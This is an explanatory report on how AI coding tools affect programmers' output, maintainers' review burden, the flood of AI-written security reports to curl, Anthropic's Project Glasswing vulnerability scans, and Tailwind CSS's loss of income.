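If two employees each cost $100,000 a year and spend all their time programming, the calculation attributes $3,600 of value to AI for each of them, even if one maintains a free library with millions of users and the other writes reports that nobody opens. Like the national accounts, it values volunteers' work at zero and leaves out users' gains.

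The $23 billion to $38 billion is best read as what employers would have had to pay for the extra code without AI. It is a real saving only if they would have paid that much for it. Daniotti and colleagues note that AI may lower the market price of code, which would shift some of the benefit from programmers to the people who buy their work.

### What one more commit is worth

Multiplying by the rise in commits assumes that an extra commit is worth as much as an average one. For a developer who makes 28 commits a quarter, a 3.6% rise is about one extra commit, which a small change in habits could produce. For example, some programmers commit their work before letting an AI tool edit it so that they can undo any damage, which adds commits without adding software.

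The researchers found similar effects when they counted only commits that changed several files or that added libraries, so trivial edits are less likely to explain the result. But a programmer can still split one large change into several commits that each touch several files.

Some tools make commits automatically. Replit, a service that builds apps from written instructions, commits the code it generates with a standard message. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 385,668 commits with that message by December 2024. This count reflects how often the software saved code, which may have little to do with how much anyone built.

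Commits also differ in length. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by OpenHands, an AI coding agent, with 58 human commits from the same projects. The typical AI commit added 52 lines, while the typical human commit added 28. One AI commit added 143,802 lines. Counting commits understates AI's contribution if the longer commits do more. But if they only use more lines to do the same work, weighting commits by length would overstate it, just as wordy code inflates cost estimates based on lines of code.

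A larger study shows how much the choice of unit matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of when they began using AI tools. They matched each new user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a record. For people who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own, output rose as follows:

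| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Counting commits suggests that AI nearly tripled output, but counting releases, the numbered versions that developers package for people to use, suggests that it added 30%. Demirer and colleagues argue that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes, and that more code is a poor substitute for that work.

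The number of releases may understate the benefit, because each release can contain more improvements than before. But the researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the marketplaces, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. This is a good reason not to value the extra software as highly as average software, though it doesn't prove the extra software is useless, since people may need time to discover good apps.

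These effects on commits are far larger than Daniotti's. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, compared with the 13% that Daniotti's equation implies for someone who uses AI for everything. Demirer and colleagues knew when people adopted a tool, rather than inferring it from a handful of functions, which should reduce the downward bias. But people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran placebo tests with non-AI tools. The gap between the two studies is still too wide for 3.6% to be the settled effect of AI on commits, even for the tools of 2024.

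Even in a perfect count of commits, a fix to a library used in thousands of products would count the same as a spelling correction in an abandoned library. Researchers could weight commits by a project's downloads, but most changes to a popular library matter little to most of its users. Daniotti and colleagues suggest tracking resolved issues, merged code and test coverage in future. These measures are closer to useful work, though a resolved issue can also be trivial.

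### Counting agents by their traces

Khosravani and Mockus's census from June 2026 takes a different approach to detection. Instead of judging the style of the code, they searched more than 180 million repositories for signs that coding agents leave behind. There are four kinds:

- **An account of the agent's own.** OpenHands commits under its own name and email address.
- **A message.** Claude Code usually adds a line to the commit's description that credits Claude.
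- **A changed author name.** Users of the tool Aider often have "(aider)" after their names.
- **A settings file.** A project may contain a file of instructions for Copilot or Claude, even if no commit mentions either.

Searching for only one kind of sign can miss nearly all of a tool's commits. By late 2025, the researchers could attribute 850,157 commits to Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from Claude's own account. Small mistakes in a search also matter. The researchers' first search for Replit's commits in the late-2025 data found four. When they corrected it to match the wording Replit was using, they found 312,705.

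The researchers checked 495 results by hand. In the most recent data, the identification was correct for every commit they checked from an agent's own account, about 90% of those found from commit messages, and 87% of those found from author names. Some of the errors were commits by people named Claude.

In the census, Claude Code averaged about 106,000 identified commits a month between March and late 2025, and about 177,000 between December 2025 and April 2026. In projects with at least one AI commit in the later period, identified agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Part of that rise comes from how the projects were selected, because the group includes some that hadn't yet adopted an agent in December.

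The 6.7% and the 29% that Daniotti and colleagues estimated earlier measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI use had fallen. Their classifier looks for AI's style in any Python function, including code that someone pasted from a chatbot. The census counts whole commits in any language, but only those where an agent left a trace. For example, Copilot's settings file appeared in 92,276 projects by the end of 2024, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The census figure is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

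The way an agent delivers its work also affects how much of it researchers can count. A separate dataset covering December 2024 to July 2025 contains 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but the census found only 843 Codex commits. Projects often squash a pull request into one commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in that dataset. Counting only commits would therefore greatly understate the use of Codex, and counting only pull requests would do the same for Claude Code.

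This makes a study like Daniotti's harder to repeat. Researchers could replace the classifier's guesses with agents' signatures, but many heavy users of AI would then be counted as non-users. Comparing developers with their own past also requires a period when they used little AI. In a sample of 100 projects that use Copilot, Khosravani and Mockus found one large group that had a Copilot settings file within a week of starting and another that added it years later. A project that began with AI has no earlier period for comparison, and a programmer who has always used AI at the same rate adds nothing to the estimate of β.

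## Copilot and Cursor in open-source projects: who writes and who reviews

If AI lets outsiders send more code to a project, its maintainers may get more help, more reviewing to do, or both. Commit counts don't show which, and METR's trials left out reviewers' time.

Several studies have followed whole projects after Copilot or Cursor arrived. They mostly find that people produced more code, at least at first. The evidence that AI shifted work onto reviewers is weaker, and nearly all of it concerns tools from 2021 to 2025.

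### Comparing two changes

Nobody assigned these tools to projects at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without them. A common one is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that got a tool with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Suppose a tool supports some programming languages but not others, and projects make these numbers of commits a month:

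| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in supported languages | 100 | 132 | +32% |
| Projects in other languages | 60 | 66 | +10% |

The other projects grew by 10% without the tool. If the supported projects would also have grown by 10% without it, they would have reached 110 commits instead of 132, so the tool's effect is 22 commits, or 20%. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect as 32 commits.

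The assumption that both groups would have changed alike is called parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving together before the tool arrived. Even if they were, something else may have affected only one group at the same time. If a popular new Python framework had come out that month, researchers using this method would attribute the extra Python commits to the tool.

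### Copilot's preview in Microsoft's projects

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. The preview ran on a version of GPT-3 and only completed code. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++. Their data run from July 2020 to July 2022. They chose Microsoft because its staff and GitHub's were probably the main users of the preview, but they couldn't see who used it.

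After the preview, projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. Rework rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues measure rework by the commits that people add to a pull request after first submitting it. A 2024 study of Copilot by Song and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, also found that projects received more code but took longer to integrate it.

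Xu and colleagues treat rework as a sign of technical debt, the later work a project takes on when someone chooses a quick solution over a sound one. Rework is a better measure of the effort needed to get code accepted, because it happens before the merge and the contributor often does it. If a reviewer catches a fault and the contributor repairs it, the project has avoided that debt.

To see who did the extra work, the researchers divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before the preview.

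| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people submit more code, and that core contributors (the most active quarter of contributors) wrote less because they had to review it.

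The figures only partly support this. The 6.5% rise in reviews has a confidence interval from about −1% to +14%, so it could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that core contributors spread their reviewing over about 5% more projects. Their own pull requests didn't fall significantly, and the estimate is a small rise, so they may have been packing the same work into fewer commits.

The extra reviewing also looks too small to explain the drop in commits. Before Copilot, the average core contributor made 976 commits and completed 166 reviews a year. The researchers calculate that Copilot added about 10 reviews and reduced commits by 164. For the extra reviews to have caused the drop, each one would have to displace about 16 commits.

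Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern in the table. Someone who made unusually many commits one year will probably make fewer the next, and someone who made unusually few will probably make more, so grouping people by their past commits would produce a similar pattern even if Copilot had no effect. Comparing each quarter of the contributors with equally active people in the unsupported languages would remove the problem. Xu and colleagues say they estimated each group separately, which may have done this, but the equations they print give all contributors the same monthly trend. If they used those equations, some of the 43.5% rise and the 19% fall has nothing to do with AI. The results for whole projects don't have this weakness.

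### Maintainers who got Copilot free

When GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, it kept the tool free for maintainers of the most popular open-source projects, which it selected by ranking projects with a formula and setting a cutoff. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compared maintainers whose projects ranked within 100 places of the cutoff on either side. Maintainers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, apart from the free Copilot. This method, called regression discontinuity, works only if people can't manipulate their position, and maintainers knew neither the formula nor the cutoff.

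The maintainers who qualified shifted towards coding, which rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44% of their GitHub activity to 49%. Project management, which includes handling bug reports and reviewing pull requests, fell by 10 points, from about 40% to 30%. They reviewed fewer pull requests and opened fewer in other people's projects, but sent more code straight to projects where they didn't need permission. They also worked in projects with far fewer other people. The shift was largest in the first year and smaller in the second. For most of the study, Copilot only completed code and had no chat.

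The extra coding doesn't seem to have come at the expense of security. Projects whose maintainers qualified had 33.9% fewer critical vulnerabilities.

The direction of the shift is easier to believe than its size. Free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points, from 10% to 16%, because anyone could buy it for $10 a month and GitHub didn't tell maintainers that they qualified for a free copy. If only the 16% who used Copilot changed how they worked, project management's share of their activity would have had to fall by more than 60 points to lower the average for everyone by 10. But project management made up only about 40% of the typical maintainer's activity to begin with. Unless Copilot's users had been doing far more of it than other maintainers, or their use of Copilot also changed other people's work, the comparison must reflect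 something besides Copilot.

### Why maintainers might review both more and less

Xu's core contributors reviewed more and made fewer commits, while Hoffmann's maintainers reviewed less and coded more. Both can be right, because a maintainer's own Copilot and other people's Copilots may have opposite effects. Suppose a maintainer spends 20 hours a week on a project:

| Who has Copilot | Hours coding | Hours reviewing |
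|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 8 |
| Outside contributors only | 10 | 10 |
| Outside contributors and the maintainer | 11 | 9 |

Outside contributors who use Copilot send more pull requests, so the maintainer loses two hours of coding time. The maintainer regains one of those hours by using Copilot too.

Hoffmann and colleagues compare the last two rows. Maintainers on both sides of the cutoff receive pull requests from outsiders with Copilot, so the extra reviewing cancels out and the difference is only the hour regained. Xu and colleagues compare the first row with the last, because the preview reached many users of a programming language at once. They would find one hour less coding and one hour more reviewing.

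The two studies also cover different people and measure different outcomes. Many of the core contributors in Xu's study probably worked for Microsoft and may have had to review whatever arrived, whereas an independent maintainer can leave a pull request unanswered. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly report shares of activity, and the share that goes to reviewing can fall simply because someone codes more. When the maintainers they studied moved to smaller projects, other people may have taken over the reviewing in the larger ones, which a study of the maintainers alone would miss.

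### A burst of code from Cursor

Cursor's newer versions could edit several files at once and, from November 2024, act as an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a settings file to identify 806 projects that had adopted one of these versions between January 2024 and March 2025. It used difference-in-differences to compare them with similar projects that had no such file, and followed both groups until August 2025.

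Output rose sharply for two months, then returned to about its usual level. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and at the peak people were adding nearly four times as many lines as expected. After output fell back, there were still more warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults, and the complexity score, which reflects how hard the code is to follow, also stayed higher.

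He and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a different version of difference-in-differences, and its results for quality were quite different:

| Average change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% |
| Complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% |

With the alternative method, only the rise in lines added is statistically significant. This method estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted Cursor in each month, often fewer than 100, so it may be too imprecise to detect a real decline in quality. He et al. therefore prefer their main method but advise caution about the quality results.

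Both quality measures are project totals, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a separate analysis that accounted for growth, the researchers found no additional effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% rise in complexity. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would probably have gained about as many warnings. Many of the new warnings also seem to have been minor. In a rough sample, the biggest increases were in warnings about naming and leftover code such as unused variables, though security warnings also rose.

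He and colleagues found that technical debt slows later work, but not enough to explain why the gain disappeared. They estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think it more likely disappeared because many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in output continued in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings.

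*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has more direct evidence of when people used AI. It draws on 13,360 conversations with Cursor, Copilot or Claude Code that developers saved alongside their code, collected from September 2024 to March 2026. In 608 projects that were already on GitHub before their first saved conversation, average monthly commits fell from 19.2 before that conversation to 7.7 after it, excluding the month of the conversation itself. In a subset of 114 more established projects, commits rose briefly and then declined, much as in the Cursor study.

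Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that AI slowed the projects down. Many were new, and activity in new projects often drops after the early work. The share of commits that included a saved conversation fell from 33% in the first month to 4% after a year, but people may have stopped saving conversations rather than stopped using AI.

Fang and colleagues found no broad decline in quality. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits, but mainly because there were fewer commits of other kinds, and automated test results barely changed. The average time to resolve an issue, such as a bug report, rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days, which could mean that maintainers were overloaded or that they had lost interest. The typical project had only one active contributor, so the study provides little evidence about reviewing other people's code. The researchers also asked developers about this, and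 the only 25 who replied expected other people's AI-written code to be harder to maintain than their own.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents from around 2025 and finds that 71.5% were merged. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, whose pull requests were usually decided on within an hour, and 43% for Copilot, which by then included an agent.

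A quick merge may not involve an independent reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster, points out that the person running Codex or Claude Code often controls the merge. Devin and Copilot submit work from bot accounts, so somebody else has to accept it. In five projects where the same maintainers handled pull requests from both humans and agents, they merged 80% of the humans' but only 41% of the agents'. Nearly all the agent pull requests were Devin's. The gap arose when reviewers decided whether to approve, and approved pull requests from agents were as likely to be merged as those from humans.

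When the acceptance rate is low, reviewers spend more time for each contribution merged. If every pull request takes half an hour to review, that time is about 38 minutes at an 80% acceptance rate and 73 minutes at 41%. The difference may be smaller in practice because reviewers can dismiss bad work quickly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research which found that most rejected agent pull requests received no comments on specific lines of code, and that reviewers abandoned many of them.

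AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 45% of agent pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with comments only from humans. Maintainers may have left the least promising submissions to AI reviewers, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviews are worse. But it gives little reason to think that AI reviewers were saving maintainers much work.

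Having to change code soon after merging it can be a sign that it had problems. *Will It Survive?* (2026) follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects and finds that people didn't modify agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) separates agents by type and finds that within 14 days, people had changed 8.3% of lines from human-supervised agents, 12% of Devin's lines and 9.6% of human-written lines.

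These comparisons depend on what researchers count. Many projects contain copies of other people's libraries, and including them raised from 30% to 50% the share of human-written lines that people later modified, which made agents' code look more durable by comparison. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Popescu and colleagues that found more changes after merging when agents had contributed. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because people leave code alone when it works, but also when nobody uses it or understands it well enough to change it.

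### Whose hour is scarcer

Suppose AI saves a project's contributors 10 hours a week, and its reviewers spend 6 more hours checking what they send. Counting every hour equally, the project gains 4 hours. But an hour of reviewing may be harder to replace than an hour of contributing, because only a few people know the project well enough to review. If one reviewer's hour is worth *s* contributor hours, then:

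> Net gain in contributor hours = 10 − 6 × *s*

| Value of a reviewer's hour, in contributor hours | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | +4 |
| 1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −8 |

The value of *s* depends on what each person would otherwise have done. In a project with two months of pull requests waiting for review, another hour from a contributor makes the queue longer, while another hour from a reviewer gets a finished fix to users. The reviewer's hour could easily be worth three of the contributor's, and in that case AI would leave the project worse off. In a company project whose paid reviewers have time to spare, *s* might be close to 1. It also matters whether reviewing teaches newcomers enough that some of them become reviewers, since part of the six hours then goes toward training future reviewers.

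Reviewers are often volunteers, so they can quit. Surveys that Hoffmann and colleagues cite suggest that open-source developers would rather write code than manage projects, so an extra hour of reviewing may be less pleasant than the hour of coding it replaces. If the submissions are worthless, as with false security reports, users gain nothing that offsets the reviewers' six hours.

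## AI-written security reports and the time of curl's maintainers

curl is a free program and library for moving data to and from internet addresses. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thinks it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Stenberg counts 1,465 people whose code curl has accepted, but only seven people examine reports of security flaws. Stenberg works on curl full-time, partly thanks to companies that buy support contracts. Some of the others may have only three hours a week for it.

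In 2025, curl's maintainers received a flood of worthless security reports, partly because of AI. The reports became much better in 2026, and the maintainers had even more work.

### The bounty and why it ended

From April 2019, people could earn a reward for reporting a real vulnerability in curl (a fault that an attacker could use). They sent their reports through HackerOne, a company that hosts such schemes, and the Internet Bug Bounty project funded the rewards. By the time the scheme ended, Stenberg had counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

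For years, more than 15% of security reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", chatbot text describing a flaw that didn't exist. Most of the rest were also wrong, and he suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters less visibly.

Three or four members of the team worked on each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At the upper end, one false report could use up all the time a part-time member had for curl that week. The team received eight reports in one week of July 2025.

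| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Three weeks of December 2025 | 27 on HackerOne | 2 (7%) |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 average | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | No figure given |

The December figures come from Stenberg's weekly email newsletter. On 20 December he reported twelve submissions on HackerOne, none of them confirmed, and said he felt he had done nothing else that week. But good reports were arriving by email at the same time, and people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December.

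Stenberg ended the rewards for security reports on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit what he called "made up lies". He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so he moved reporting back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### Better reports and more of them

Security reports became less frequent in February, but from March they came faster than ever. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Nearly all the reports still showed signs of AI use. Many of those that didn't describe a vulnerability described an ordinary bug.

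Improved AI tools probably explain more of the rise in report quality than the end of the bounty does. When Stenberg asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, people from more than twenty said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and he doesn't say how many of those projects had ever paid for reports. Bounties also hadn't led to a surge in reports everywhere. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, while curl's volume rose sharply. Ending the bounty may still have deterred some of the worst submissions.

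By late May the team was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Stenberg spent almost all his days on them and worked more than his usual 50 hours a week. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He writes that he could have ignored the reports, but he and his colleagues felt responsible for software they had helped to put on every device.

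A valid report makes more work than an invalid one. Once the team confirms a flaw, someone has to write a fix, identify the affected versions, agree the details with the person who reported it and write a public advisory. Each flaw also gets a number in CVE, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg's running totals imply that curl published or fixed about 67 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-October, including 22 in a single release.

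### Flaws that AI tools found

The real flaws that AI tools have found in curl are as well documented as the false reports. Over eight to ten months up to May 2026, scans with three AI tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Stenberg thinks a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. In his email of 26 June, he credits the firm behind AISLE with finding six of the vulnerabilities fixed in that week's release. The oldest flaw fixed in that release had been in curl since March 2001.

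The report of the year's most serious flaw also came from an AI company. Luna Tong at Anthropic sent it in September after using the company's new scanner for open-source software. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it "high" (the second most serious of its four grades) and brought the next release forward by two weeks. curl had published only two other flaws with that rating since 2021.

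Most claims from AI tools fail this kind of checking, even when a skilled person runs the tool. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 June that the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Open-source projects could apply through Alpha-Omega, a security project of the Linux Foundation.

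Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but after weeks of waiting he instead got a report from someone who had run the model for him. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but also that any project that hasn't yet scanned its code with AI will probably find a huge number of faults when it does.

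Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its wider search of open-source software, which uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The totals on 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models listed | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
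| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94% is a weaker result than it looks. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because they had asked for unchecked findings. The security company VulnCheck doubted an earlier figure of 91.4% after comparing the public record with curl's experience, because the record contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones.

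The number of patches is better evidence of benefit, because someone who knows the code decided that each one was worth making. In May, according to a copy of the totals posted by Openwall (2026), maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. By November the number of patches had grown more than sixfold, but reports without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low count suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic explains the low number by saying that it misses some unannounced patches and that its own reports are adding to the load on already overloaded maintainers. In its May update, Anthropic said some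 maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos brought a clear jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which would mainly benefit the people who read the reports.

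Mythos's scan of curl produced one confirmed flaw, but earlier tools had clearly not found all of curl's vulnerabilities. By 12 June, Stenberg had 18 waiting for the next release, and the October release fixed another 22, though some of the later finds may have come from newer tools or concerned newer code. Epoch AI, which uses curl as a hard test, reads too much into one scan when it takes the single flaw as a sign that earlier tools had already found what Mythos could find.

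### An account in hours

By Stenberg's figures, three or four people each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. For a rough estimate, the average is assumed to be 3.5 hours a report in both 2025 and 2026.

| Per week | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15% |
| Hours examining reports that weren't vulnerabilities | 6.7 | 20.8 |
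| Hours examining reports that were | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Hours of examination per confirmed vulnerability | 70 | 23 |

The team spent a third as much time examining reports for each real flaw as before, but the hours spent on reports that weren't vulnerabilities tripled. This is a big improvement if judged only by efficiency, but a disaster if judged only by the team's weekly workload. Some of the hours spent on unconfirmed reports in 2026 were still useful, because many of those reports led to a bug fix.

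Stenberg alone was spending most of a very long week on security, so either the total of 24.5 hours must be too low or examining reports must be the smaller part of the job. The other hours probably went to fixes and advisories, for which he gives no times. Longer reports may also take longer to check, and Stenberg's email of 27 December mentions one of 736 lines.

On the other side of the account is the harm that users avoid. For a single flaw this is:

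> Harm avoided = chance that someone would have used the flaw × damage if they had

Neither the chance that the flaw would cause damage nor the size of that damage is known. If the damage would be $10 million, the fix is worth $10,000 at a chance of one in 1,000, but only $100 at one in 100,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, 23 hours of examination cost $2,300, which is less than the fix is worth in the first case and more in the second.

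Stenberg points out that every published flaw also creates work for security teams around the world. Suppose 10,000 organisations each spend one hour, at $100, installing a release that fixes 22 flaws. The total is $1 million, or about $45,000 a flaw, twenty times what the curl team's examination cost. The benefit of fixing a serious flaw in software this widely used could easily be far larger, but it almost certainly isn't for a flaw that appears only with a combination of settings nobody uses. Stenberg says AI tools now report many flaws of that kind.

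AI also raises the chance of harm in the formula. A fault that nobody noticed for 25 years may have posed little danger while people had to find it by reading code. Attackers can now run the same AI tools as defenders, so fixing the fault has become more valuable. But AI made some of the avoided harm more likely, so not all of it should count as a net benefit of AI.

| Entry | What exists | How firm it is |
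|---|---|---|
| Reports received and confirmed | curl's records | Measured |
| Bugs fixed after AI scans | 200–300 in curl | Roughly counted, but their value is a guess |
| Hours examining reports | Stenberg's estimate per report | Measurable, if the team kept timesheets |
| Hours on fixes and advisories | No figures | Measurable in the same way |
| Users' hours installing updates | No figures | A survey could estimate them |
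| Strain on maintainers | Their own descriptions | A guess, if put in money |
| Breaches avoided | No figures | A guess |

None of these entries is a sale. The bounty of about $1,150 was the closest to a price, but it rewarded the finder and didn't reflect the team's hours or the users' safety. Stenberg wrote in an email of 8 August 2025 that he had spent several hours one Sunday that month tracking down a reported fault, which was real. Output statistics don't count those hours, because support contracts bring in the same money whether he spends an evening on a bug or with his family. An unpaid colleague's time would count as zero. The statistics also don't count a prevented breach, but if the breach happened, the fees of the experts who cleaned up afterwards would count as sales.

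### Protecting the team's time

People who know the code still have to check each possible flaw, even though finding one now takes very little effort. The remedies differ mainly in who bears the burden of checking.

Charging for reports would shift some of the burden from maintainers to senders. Under the bounty, a report with a 5% chance of earning $1,150 was worth $57.50 on average to its sender, and AI could write it in minutes. A deposit of about $60, returned only for real flaws, would have eliminated that gain. Stenberg has resisted the idea because international payments and refunds are a burden to handle, and because a fee would deter people with genuine findings. Ending the bounty removed the same gain without those problems. A fee now would fall mostly on people who already report flaws without pay.

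Asking for proof seems better suited to the reports of 2026. Stenberg wants a short explanation written by a human, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a patch, even an imperfect one. Somebody has to do this work anyway, and a reporter with AI can often do it with little effort. But a script only shows that something odd happens, so the team still has to decide whether it could hurt anyone. Many of the AI-assisted reports now fail that test.

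Closing the reporting channel gave the quickest relief. In July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg says the maintainers felt better within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation, work the reports had apparently been displacing. He knew of no emergency during the month. The pause didn't remove any flaws, though, and by October the team had 22 to announce.

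Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were graded below "high", so the change covers most of the work. Stenberg admits that public reporting gives attackers a little more time to use minor flaws before users get the fix. He expects more people to share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it.

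**Paying maintainers** is the only one of these measures that adds to the hours available instead of rationing them. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers deal with the influx of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Split evenly among the 680 projects that Anthropic alone had contacted by November, that would be about $18,000 each, at best a few months of one programmer's pay. Anthropic added a $35 million fund in August, but it consists of credits for using Claude, according to Open Source For You. Maintainers can use the credits for scans and draft patches, which may save them time, but the credits don't pay anyone to judge the results.

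curl's commercial users could pay for that judgement themselves. The July closure gave them a reason to, since a support contract was the only way to have a flaw dealt with that month. Not one new customer signed up. Stenberg takes this to mean that they weren't worried, but it is also how people behave towards a public good: each company can expect curl to get fixed whether or not it pays.

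## Tailwind CSS: more use, fewer visitors, less income

curl's maintainers heard from more outsiders than they could cope with. The makers of Tailwind CSS, a free library for designing web pages, had the opposite problem. More people used their library, but fewer came to the website where the makers found paying customers.

In January 2026 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, wrote in a GitHub comment that his company had just laid off 75% of its engineers "because of the brutal impact AI has had on our business" (quoted in Willison 2026). He wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but traffic to its documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%.

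### How readers paid for a free library

CSS is the language that controls how a web page looks. Tailwind gives programmers a large set of ready-made styles, which they apply by adding short labels to a page's code. People looked up these labels in the documentation, where some noticed that Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, also sold products. The main one was a collection of finished page components, such as menus and forms. Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, gives the price as a one-time payment of $299 for one person or $979 for a team of up to 25, with lifetime access. According to Wathan, people found out about the paid products only through the documentation.

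His comment was a reply to a November 2025 pull request, in which a developer had offered to add a version of the documentation that AI models could read more easily. Wathan turned it down the day after the layoffs, because it would mean fewer readers and so fewer customers. Gooding points out that the models could already get the documentation by crawling the website, so the refusal was largely symbolic.

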